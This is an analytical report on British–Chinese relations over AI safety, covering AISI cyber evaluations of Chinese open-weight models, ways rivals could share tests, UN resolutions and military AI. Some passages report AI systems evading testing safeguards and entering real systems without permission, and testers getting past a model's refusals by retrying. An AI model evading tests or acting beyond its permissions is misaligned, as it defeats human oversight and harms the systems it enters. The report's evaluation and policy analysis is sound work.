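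CnAISDA's influence within China was uncertain when the Carnegie Endowment published its study in June 2025. It is also unclear whether CnAISDA can obtain unreleased models from Chinese companies, as AISI does from American ones. If it cannot, the two bodies could compare research but not offer each other the same kind of access. Carnegie still sees CnAISDA as an opening for foreign governments, partly because they can learn from it how China's approach to frontier AI is changing.

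China is not a member of the international network of AI safety institutes. It was not among the governments that planned the network in Seoul, and it had no obvious institution to represent it until CnAISDA launched in 2025.

China now has a counterpart to the network's members, so its absence more likely reflects a lack of trust, because members work on tests together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) notes that members ran a pilot exercise using Inspect and a Singaporean tool called Moonshot. If China joined, the network might have to reserve its more sensitive work for a smaller group, much as Britain divided the Bletchley Park summit into two parts.

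Singapore offers a meeting place outside the network's own work, and held an international scientific exchange on AI safety in May 2026. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists researchers from Fudan University, Zhejiang University and Huawei, and one from Japan's AI Safety Institute. Singapore has also organised a challenge in which experts from several Asian countries, including China, tested how well advanced models dealt with regional languages and values (*Strengthening global AI safety*). Such tests are useful and reveal little that could help an attacker. There is no public evidence of a similar exercise between AISI and CnAISDA.

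### British tests of Chinese models

AISI can test Chinese open-weight models without China's cooperation because it can download them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports how far Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro trailed the best closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's own service. The gap gives defenders some time to prepare before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards.

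The models first attempted 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program and exploiting it. A data analyst with little knowledge of cybersecurity could do some of them, while the hardest would normally need an expert with at least ten years' experience. A model had five attempts at each task. AISI then ran each model on simulated networks, including one called "The Last Ones", in which a model has to complete a 32-step attack across about 20 machines without human help. AISI estimates that this attack would take an expert roughly 20 hours.

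On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, released five months before it. The Chinese models did less well on the simulated network, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse than a weaker Anthropic model. AISI concluded that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

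GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro were also cheaper. A full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. Safeguards rarely hindered the testers. V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by trying again.

AISI cautioned that it had tested only cyber capabilities and that the gap might be quite different for biology. It had not adjusted its methods to get the best out of each open-weight model, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It added that the evidence from simulated networks is weaker because there were fewer of them and they had no active defenders.

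The result also doesn't show when open-weight models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In April 2026, those two closed models made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before those jumps, so matching the two newer models could take Chinese developers longer than four to seven months.

Later that month AISI worked with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to test another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before its deadline for releasing the weights. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones", compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models.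 It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. That comes close to the Beijing red line on cyberattacks. The best American models completed the attack more often, so they are closer to the line or already over it. But developers can monitor and block users of a closed model, which they can no longer do once they release the weights.

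A warning four days before such a release might still have been useful to Moonshot or the Chinese authorities. The assessment mentions no contact with them. Britain and China could at least agree on whom to notify when one side finds a serious danger in the other's model. The warning need not reveal any secrets if the tester plans to publish the finding anyway, as in this case.

Britain has much closer arrangements with allies. In October 2026 it renewed a partnership on AI security with Canada that dates from 2024. According to the text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer, the two governments will work on compatible security standards, share sensitive reports through Five Eyes channels, and hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities and testing methods. They have committed only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. With China, Britain has one confirmed government dialogue,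 and its only published record does not mention testing.

### What rivals can safely share

Even rivals can work together on some areas of AI safety with little risk. Bucknall and colleagues identify four dangers in cooperation between rivals. It could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, or expose sensitive information beyond AI, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid. A dishonest partner might also plant a hidden flaw in shared software. The paper's case study is the United States and China, but the same concerns apply to Britain.

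The paper compares four areas of work and finds that rivals could cooperate more easily on two of them, verification and shared protocols. Verification means confirming a claim someone has already made, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model, so the tester need not discover anything new about the model. AI inspectors could work within limits like those of the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. Inspectors might still learn about a data centre's security while inside, and either side might try to build a secret weakness into the verification system. Developing that system in public would make such a weakness easier to detect.

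Protocols are written procedures and standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident or rules on what a safety framework should contain. They carry little risk if they record what both sides already know. The International AI Safety Report belongs in this group because it reviews existing research. The risk is mainly political, since governments and companies may try to shape a standard to favour their own industry.

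Shared infrastructure is riskier because a computing cluster for safety research could also train a dangerous model, although sharing general testing software like Inspect reveals very little. Joint evaluations are difficult because testers have to get a model to perform as well as it can, which they call elicitation, and a new elicitation method could make a rival's models more capable. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers, and developers later built the idea into their products.

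*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) examines more than 40 policy documents and company texts to find common ground between the United States and China. It recommends that the two governments discuss how to evaluate models for dangerous capabilities and how to keep those capabilities from non-state groups. Technical cooperation on these subjects could also reveal the most, so governments can agree that such tests are necessary and still be unable to run them together.

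Bucknall and colleagues distinguish between coordination, in which the two sides pursue the same goal separately, and collaboration, in which they work jointly. Britain and China would probably have to start with coordination. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that some areas are relatively safe for cooperation, but they do not try to measure its benefits, so their conclusion does not show that work in those areas would be worth the effort. Two of them work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS. British researchers would have to comply with legal limits on joint research.

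### An example: testing for biological misuse

Britain and China both say they want to keep AI out of terrorists' hands, so they share a reason to test whether a new model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* describes the concern that AI could make it easier for a malicious person to find the necessary knowledge and get help when something goes wrong. One way to test for this is to give two groups of novices similar tasks, let only one group use the model, and compare their results.

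The two governments could share some parts of such a test but not others:

| Part of the test | Could they share it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| General description of the threat | Yes | It can refer to novices and terrorists without naming a pathogen or method |
| Study design and format for results | Yes | Group sizes, controls and statistical methods do not reveal how to make a weapon |
| Basic testing software | Yes | Suitable tools are already public |
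| Detailed questions and correct answers | No | Together they could serve as instructions |
| Methods of elicitation | No | They could make a model more useful to an attacker |
| Full record of the model's answers | No | It would show where the model gives the most help |
| Overall result | Perhaps | It would warn the other side, but also reveal that a dangerous model exists |

In a practical version, each country would test its own models at home. Scientists would agree on the design, and each side would write its own secret questions. They would then exchange a short result, such as whether the model had passed an agreed threshold. Britain would not have to show China how to get dangerous answers from an American model, and China would not have to hand over an unreleased model.

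Separate questions could produce results that look comparable but are not, because the British test might be much harder than the Chinese one. Each team could first test the same open-weight model on a harmless subject, such as ordinary laboratory procedures. Similar scores would be some evidence that their methods were comparable, and neither team would have disclosed anything dangerous. The secret tests might still not be comparable.

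The overall result also needs careful handling. If China told Britain that an unreleased model had crossed the threshold, British officials would learn that a Chinese laboratory had a dangerous capability. Some might see the laboratory as an intelligence target, so Chinese officials might prefer to say nothing. If the model is open-weight and already public, criminals could learn from an early announcement which model to download. Each side might therefore agree to inform the developer and the other government first, and to publish later without details.

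Either government could also lie about a result, or use such easy questions that every model passed. Technical research offers a partial answer. Bucknall and colleagues point to early work on secure environments that keep test data private, and on audits whose results outsiders can verify. An outside auditor might eventually be able to confirm that a tester ran an agreed test on a particular model, without seeing the questions or the model's answers. Until these methods mature, a report of danger from the other side would be a useful warning, but its assurance that a model was safe would be weak evidence.

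## The United Nations

Britain and China are permanent members of the UN Security Council, so either could veto a binding Council decision on AI. Most of what UN members have agreed on AI comes from the General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote and none has a veto. Assembly resolutions on subjects such as AI do not bind governments.

### The Security Council meeting of July 2023

On 18 July 2023, fifteen weeks before the Bletchley Park summit, Britain used its month as president of the UN Security Council to hold a debate on AI, which Secretary-General António Guterres called the Council's first. James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, chaired it. The outside speakers were Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Yi Zeng, who later became China's nominee on the panel advising the International AI Safety Report.

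Speaking for Britain, Cleverly set out four principles for AI, according to the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023). He said AI should be "open", meaning that it supports freedom and democracy, and "responsible", meaning that it is consistent with the rule of law and human rights. It should also be "secure", meaning safe and predictable by design, and "resilient", so that the public trusts it and critical systems are protected.

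China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, offered five principles:

- Ethics should come first, and each country should be free to govern AI according to its own conditions.
- AI should be safe and controllable, and people should be able to "press the pause button at critical moments".
- Developing countries should have equal access to AI and more say in decisions about it.
- Countries should cooperate openly and oppose "exclusive clubs".
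- AI should serve peaceful purposes.

Cleverly and Zhang both used the word "open", but Cleverly meant political freedom and Zhang meant access to technology. Zhang accused "certain developed countries" of obstructing other countries' technological progress, presumably referring to American chip controls.

The two governments were closer on safety. Zhang wanted people to evaluate AI systems throughout their life cycle and to have a way to warn each other about risks. He also said that leading companies should avoid developing technologies that might have serious negative consequences, which is stronger than anything China accepted in the Bletchley Declaration. However, he made these proposals only in a speech and did not say who would decide that a technology was too risky.

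They differed more on where governments should do this work. Zhang supported a central coordinating role for the UN. Cleverly called for "the widest coalition" and praised work by UN agencies, but he also listed the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe, none of which includes China. He then announced the autumn summit in Britain.

Guterres went further than either of them. He welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI and named the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, as one possible model. Zeng more modestly suggested a Council working group of experts. Brazil's ambassador thought the Assembly was better suited to long-term discussion and warned against treating AI too much as a security matter. So even governments that wanted the UN to lead did not agree on which part of it should. The Council adopted no resolution at the meeting.

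### The two resolutions of 2024

The United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, adopted on 21 March 2024. American diplomats negotiated it with 120 countries for more than three months and took in comments from many of them, including China, according to VOA (2024). The Assembly endorsed AI systems that are "safe, secure and trustworthy" and stressed the need to narrow the digital divide so that all countries can benefit. It also asked states not to use AI systems they cannot operate in line with human rights law.

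Britain was an early supporter of the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI and is listed as a sponsor on the draft, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*. China was not yet a backer on 14 March 2024, when the supporters issued the *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (EEAS, 2024). Bloomberg (2024) reported that it joined the co-sponsors "at the last minute". The final number of co-sponsors was 123, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024).

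China led the second resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 July. Member states resolved to close the gaps in AI between and within countries. They encouraged richer states to offer training, technical help, joint research laboratories and transfers of technology "on mutually agreed terms", which leaves companies and governments free to refuse. They also asked the Secretary-General to report on the difficulties developing countries face, but gave him no extra money for this.

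The resolution's wording suggests that China had to compromise. China's Global AI Governance Initiative opposes technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures, but the resolution contains neither phrase. Member states instead noted "with concern" that actions contrary to international law could hinder innovation in AI, and they called for a "non-discriminatory business environment". China can read both passages as criticism of American export controls, while the United States can deny that its controls break any law. Member states also supported a central role for the UN, but only in international development cooperation. China wants a much broader role, with the UN as the main channel for AI governance.

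The resolution also draws on American and British language. It repeats the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", requires respect for human rights and intellectual property, and calls on countries to consider both the risks and the benefits of open-source AI. In the published accounts of his speech at Bletchley Park, China's vice-minister had pressed for open-source release without mentioning risks. The resolution excludes military uses of AI.

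Britain was not a sponsor of China's draft resolution on AI when China tabled it in the UN General Assembly. The sponsors at that point included Nigeria, Pakistan, Qatar, Venezuela and Zambia. More countries joined later, and Britain may have been one of them. Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) gives the total as more than 140. The United States also supported the resolution, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

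The Assembly adopted both resolutions without a vote, according to the UN press releases *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good* and *Worried about Increasing Extreme Violence Worldwide*. Adoption by consensus means that no member state objected strongly enough to demand a vote, not that they all liked the text or plan to act on it. A government that dislikes a few paragraphs of a non-binding resolution has little reason to annoy its sponsors by opposing it. Xinhua described more than 140 countries as "saying yes" to the Chinese resolution, apparently counting co-sponsors as votes.

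Co-sponsorship is better evidence of support, because a government has to ask for it. Britain co-sponsored the American resolution from the start, while China joined late. But supporting either resolution required little of either country, because both texts cover safety in general terms and development in more detail, and neither commits anyone to testing frontier models. Bloomberg described the two resolutions mainly as part of a contest between Washington and Beijing to write the rules, in which Britain supported one side rather than writing rules itself.

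China has followed up its resolution through the Group of Friends on AI capacity building, which it chairs with Zambia. A meeting in New York on 5 May 2026 drew more than 120 representatives from over 50 countries and international organisations, according to Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026). Chen Jiachang, a vice-minister of science and technology, promised that China would continue its open-source approach. The group gives China regular contact with governments that have received much less attention at the meetings on frontier risk.

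### The Global Digital Compact and its two AI bodies

In September 2024, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding plan for digital technology, as part of a wider UN agreement called the Pact for the Future. In the Compact's chapter on AI, governments agreed to create two bodies: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which governments and outside groups discuss policy. The UN General Assembly set up both in August 2025 to promote sustainable development and bridge digital divides, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

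Those aims are closer to China's priorities than to Britain's concern with dangerous capabilities. The bodies also suit China because they belong to the UN. Britain accepted the Compact too, and promised China in their May 2025 dialogue that it would help advance it. Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can inspect a model or impose rules on a government, so both countries can support them without giving up much.

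The Panel and the International AI Safety Report review overlapping research, and Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the Panel. The Panel is still useful because it can reach governments that had no part in the Bletchley Park process and might regard the report as a British project. China takes part in the report, so it needs an alternative less than many developing countries do.

The Panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports that Guterres welcomed the brief and encouraged outside experts, including those at frontier AI laboratories and safety institutes, to work with the Panel. If AISI and CnAISDA both worked with it, British and Chinese testers could comment on each other's less sensitive evidence without a bilateral agreement.

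### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also proposed its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its provisional headquarters. Premier Li Qiang made the proposal at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025.

The proposal does not fit well with China's claim that the UN should be the main channel. An organisation based in Shanghai would give China a host's influence over staff and agenda, much as Britain had at Bletchley Park. China could answer that any country could join, whereas Britain chose its guests. That difference would matter if members had equal power over the organisation's work, which would depend on its voting rules and funding.

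A year later, Sun Xiaobo did not mention the organisation when he addressed the press before the 2026 conference, at least in the account published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He spoke of the Initiative, an action plan based on it and the conference itself, which he presented as a platform for international cooperation. The account is too short to show how far the plan had advanced.

If Britain joined the organisation, it would be accepting a Chinese-hosted body while it wants other countries to accept British-drafted principles. If it stayed out, China and its partners would shape the training and standards that the organisation offers to developing countries. Britain could perhaps avoid the choice by sending an observer first, as governments often do with new institutions.

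### The Call for Control and the Council meeting of September 2026

On 21 September 2026 President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. It had 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. In the text, which the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reproduces, they made three requests:

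- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents.
- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

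The leaders cited recent accidents as a reason to act, referring to AI systems that had evaded testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) gave the example of the July breach of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models.

Britain and China were missing from the Finnish list of signatories, as were the United States, France, Japan and India. Darren Jones criticised Burnham for avoiding the Call. The list dates from the launch and the Call remained open, so it cannot show whether either government signed later. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no technical thresholds. Signing would therefore have committed Britain or China to a general direction, not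 to specific rules.

Each government could have found something to like, since China already wanted a UN institution and Britain already paid for independent testing. But mandatory testing would go beyond Britain's voluntary system, and "sufficient access" for independent evaluators might mean letting foreigners examine unreleased Chinese models. Britain also had its own plan for global principles, which Burnham took to the UN that week.

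American policy is another likely reason for British caution. The Jakarta Post reported that two days before the launch, President Trump had vowed not to allow the "destruction" of the AI industry. Yet Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore and the European Commission's president signed the Call, although they too are close to the United States and had joined Britain in the Bletchley Park testing agreement. Britain may feel more American pressure than they do because AISI has access to American models.

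The Security Council met on AI two days later, on 23 September, and heard briefings from Bengio and the heads of three companies. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported common standards for measuring capabilities, fast reporting of incidents and secure channels for warnings about new vulnerabilities. Clark had told the Council in 2023 that nobody had standards for testing frontier systems, and three years later the heads of the leading companies were still asking governments to write them.

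Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways to verify commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and notification of incidents that affect global security. Britain and China have both joined a treaty that already bans biological weapons, so most of the value of the AI ban would come from verifying it.

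Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, was more worried about a few companies and countries holding all the powerful AI. He wanted more open-source tools and a requirement to share full records of what AI agents do. His argument for openness resembles China's, though China has not offered to make its companies publish such records.

Xinhua's report covers the briefers but not the member states, so it gives no British or Chinese response to these proposals. Any of the five permanent members could block a Council decision to adopt them, and the Trump administration opposes much weaker measures.

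### One main channel or several smaller groups

China has repeated its preference for the UN even while making bilateral arrangements. On 28 September 2026 a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun whether China's new AI dialogue with the United States marked a change of policy. Guo replied that the UN should still be the main channel and that China was also willing to talk to Washington directly (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026). China evidently objects to groups that make rules without it, not to small meetings that include it.

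The best argument for the UN is that decisions made in a handful of countries will affect people everywhere. An open-weight model can reach a hospital in Zambia as easily as a bank in London, and an attack that uses it can also cross borders. A government that had no say in the standards has less reason to enforce them, and may suspect that the countries that wrote them were protecting their own companies. Guterres made a similar argument in 2023, when he said that the need for global standards made the UN the ideal place to develop them. China also has an interest in a UN role, because many developing countries share its views on equal access and non-interference.

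Britain has shown its preference for smaller groups mainly by organising summits and building partnerships among testing institutes. The best argument for smaller groups is that few countries have companies that build frontier models, and fewer still have people who can test them. These testers need to exchange results quickly and in confidence, sometimes before a model's release, and they cannot do that in front of 193 governments. Negotiating with every government also tends to remove specifics from a text. The governments that worked on testing at Bletchley Park named the risks they would test for, while the two Assembly resolutions of the following year contain nothing comparable.

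In principle, the two approaches could fit together. A small group could develop tests, and the UN could help other countries use the tests and give those countries a chance to object. But whoever writes the first version of a standard has most of the influence over it, so China would not be satisfied with a UN that only approved work by Britain and its allies.

The British argument for meeting in small groups is also a weak reason to leave China out. The argument is that only a few countries have frontier developers, but China is one of them. Excluding China requires a separate argument about trust, which would apply equally if the same few governments met at the UN.

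## Military AI and nuclear weapons

Britain and China both plan to use AI in their armed forces and say that people must stay in control of it. They have hardly discussed military AI with each other, and neither the Bletchley Declaration nor China's readout of the 2025 bilateral dialogue covers it. Their positions have to be inferred from three summits on military AI, the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, and votes at the UN General Assembly.

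### The summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits in The Hague in February 2023. According to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, 57 states agreed to the summit's Call to Action. They included Britain, China and every other permanent member of the Security Council except Russia.

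REAIM's Call to Action (2023) placed few demands on its supporters, who promised to "work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable" for military decisions that involve AI. They invited states to write national strategies, train personnel and exchange good practice. They accepted that armed forces could lose an advantage by adopting AI too slowly, or cause accidental harm by adopting it without enough testing. The text has no clause on nuclear weapons and does not ban any weapon. China signed it but recommended working through the UN, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*.

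Britain co-hosted the second summit, held in Seoul in September 2024, with the Netherlands, Singapore and Kenya (Dawn's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in military*). Britain endorsed the resulting Blueprint for Action, but China did not (*International Guidelines for Military AI*). South Korea's Foreign Ministry said 61 states supported the blueprint.

REAIM's Blueprint for Action (2024) calls for legal reviews, rigorous testing and "appropriate human involvement", including human judgement and control over the use of force. It also calls for preventing AI from contributing to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. News coverage of China's refusal to endorse it, such as GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024), focused on a clause calling for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China does not seem to have given a public reason for refusing.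 It probably did not object to the principle of human control, since Xi Jinping accepted a shorter version of it two months later.

The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration at first, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The list of signatories in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45 and includes Britain but not China or the United States. At the main AI summits, Britain had made the same choice as the United States about whether to sign.

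REAIM's Pathways to Action (2026) is more practical than the two earlier texts. It asks armed forces to keep records that investigators can follow after an accident, set out clear chains of command, and ensure that AI systems advising commanders support human judgement rather than replace it. Governments would share information on their policies and legal reviews "where consistent with national security", and would consider arrangements for talking to each other in a crisis. The text drops the nuclear clause, which RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) calls unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they use their arsenals.

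China sent Li Chijiang, deputy head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, which had also led the AI dialogue with Britain. According to the ministry's summary, translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, Li said that weapons should always remain under human control and that China would not enter an AI arms race. He also said China would "advance military intelligentization", the Chinese term for building AI into the armed forces. The summary gives no reason for China's refusal to sign.

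Jin Liang, a reporter for the state-run Beijing Daily, offered four reasons: "responsible use" was too vague, the rules could lock in a Western lead, China needed room to develop its own systems, and compliance would be hard to verify. The first and third reasons are hard to reconcile, because a voluntary text with vague principles and an exception for national security would hardly have restricted China's research. The complaint about Western rule-making is more convincing, and it fits China's preference for the UN. But China had signed the first text in the series, so the later text's greater detail may also have mattered.

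### China's five criteria and Britain's single test

Governments discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This treaty restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides these weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. An unacceptable system has five characteristics:

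- **Lethality:** it carries a sufficient lethal charge.
- **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or exercises control at any stage of the task.
- **Impossibility of termination:** once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it.
- **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
- **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

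China suggests a treaty ban on systems that have all five features. Such a weapon would endanger its owner as well as the enemy, so hardly any commander would want one, and the ban would restrict China very little. Gerald Mako, a researcher at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, similarly argues in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that the definition leaves out many systems that China is developing, some of which might still be unable to tell civilians from soldiers.

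China defends the narrow line by arguing that an attack has several stages, from observation to action, and that autonomy at one stage need not cause indiscriminate harm. The argument is good for a drone that finds its own route and takes photographs, but much weaker for a machine that also chooses whom to kill.

China's support for a ban was limited even before it published these criteria. In April 2018 it called for a new protocol banning the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development. On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a competition for autonomous drone swarms, according to CNAS's *China’s Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018).

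Britain's 2022 policy, published with its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy, sets a single test: a system that identifies, selects and attacks targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" is unacceptable. Campaigners welcomed the policy but complained that it lacked detail, as the title of UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* indicates. "Context-appropriate" gives the government applying it wide discretion. It can mean that a person approves each strike, or only that a person sets the area and time limit in advance.

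Britain is also cautious about a treaty. The Foreign Office minister Stephen Doughty told Parliament in November 2025 that the CCW was the right forum because it was "inclusive, expert and consensus based" (Doughty (2025), in *Autonomous Weapons*). He supported its work on elements of an agreement "without prejudging its nature", which leaves open whether the agreement would be legally binding. In a working paper from the same month, the United Kingdom (2025) praised the negotiators' draft but did not commit to a treaty. Britain did not join the 42 states, including France and Germany, that declared the draft ready for formal negotiations, according to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*.

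A working paper from China (2025) also calls the CCW the "most appropriate forum", so the two governments, unusually, prefer the same venue. Britain likes small groups that can move quickly on frontier AI, but for weapons it favours a large body that includes Russia and the United States and lets Britain veto rules it dislikes.

### A loitering munition that can be recalled

A loitering munition is a drone that carries a warhead and circles an area until it finds something to attack. Suppose one picks its own target from a list of vehicle types, and an operator can call it back at any time before its final dive.

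The munition is lethal by China's criteria, but someone can stop it with the recall signal. That alone would exclude it from the proposed ban, which covers only systems that meet all five conditions. It probably fails other conditions too, because an operator who watches the flight has some control, a list of vehicle types limits the targets, and software that does not change in flight does not evolve.

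Britain's answer depends on how the army uses the weapon. If one operator is watching one munition over open desert and has a minute to react, the power to recall it might well count as appropriate involvement. That power would be almost useless if the same operator were responsible for forty munitions over a town, each diving within seconds. Britain could then call the weapon unacceptable even though its design had not changed, while China's ban would still not apply.

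China could reply that its paper has a second safeguard, which requires acceptable weapons to obey the laws of war, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, and to let people suspend them at any time. A munition that often mistook school buses for troop carriers would fail this standard. It would still fall outside China's ban on unacceptable weapons, however, and the paper leaves each country to decide what to do about weapons the ban does not cover.

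Jamming complicates both answers, because an operator who loses the radio link can no longer recall the munition. China's text does not make clear whether a weapon designed to be stoppable still counts as stoppable once it no longer responds. Under the British test, a commander who expected jamming would presumably have to rely on other limits, such as a small search area or a timer that ends the mission.

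Britain would condemn more uses of autonomous weapons than China would, but it has been less willing to support a treaty. China has said for years that it would accept a treaty covering a class of weapons that may never exist.

### Votes in New York and talks in Geneva

On 6 November 2025 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted on a draft resolution urging states to finish the elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons. Mako reports that 156 states voted for it, China abstained, and the United States and Russia voted against it, but he does not record Britain's vote. China's abstention matches its position that it will support a binding agreement "when the conditions are mature", meaning after everyone agrees on definitions.

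Another resolution that year, 80/23, addressed the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained. These states include Britain and China, but RSIS does not say which of the two opposed it and which abstained, or whether they voted the same way.

The UN held its first general exchange on military AI in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called military AI an "irreversible trend", said that all relevant weapons should remain under human control at all times, and wanted the UN to play "an appropriate role" (Fudan University, *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges*, 2026). China uses stronger wording for civilian AI, where it wants the UN to be the "main channel". *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that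 the United States did not attend and that Russia opposed any binding measures. Klare mentions no British statement, and Britain does not appear to have published one.

The CCW's expert group finished its work that September. By then 76 states, including a majority of the CCW's parties, supported negotiating a binding agreement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). But RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений* reports that the American and Russian delegations had removed a requirement for a person to check targets chosen by AI before a strike.

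At the CCW's five-yearly review conference, which ended on 21 November, states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules (Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026)). Diplomats blamed Russia for most of the obstruction.

China was among the states open to a new protocol, while Britain resisted binding law and preferred a voluntary agreement, according to a Guardian report summarised in Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. The summary also puts France and Germany on Britain's side, but WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) lists both among at least 50 countries calling for binding rules, so the report warrants some caution. Its description of Britain, though, fits the government's earlier silence on negotiations.

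### Human control of nuclear weapons

In 2022 Britain, France and the United States told the other members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. The Seoul Blueprint closely follows their wording in its call for states to maintain human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. China may have been reluctant to sign a formula that three Western nuclear powers had written, but this is a guess.

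When Xi and President Joe Biden met in Peru in November 2024, they agreed on a simpler principle, that humans must remain in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons (The Straits Times, *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*). The difference from the Western formula could matter in practice. If an AI system analyses radar signals and alerts a president to incoming missiles, the president still decides whether to fire, which satisfies the Xi–Biden principle. But the system has done much of the "informing" of that decision, and the Western text requires human control there too.

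The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers: Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. All but Russia have now endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a joint statement would need new agreement only from Russia. The five issued a similar joint statement in January 2022, declaring that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.

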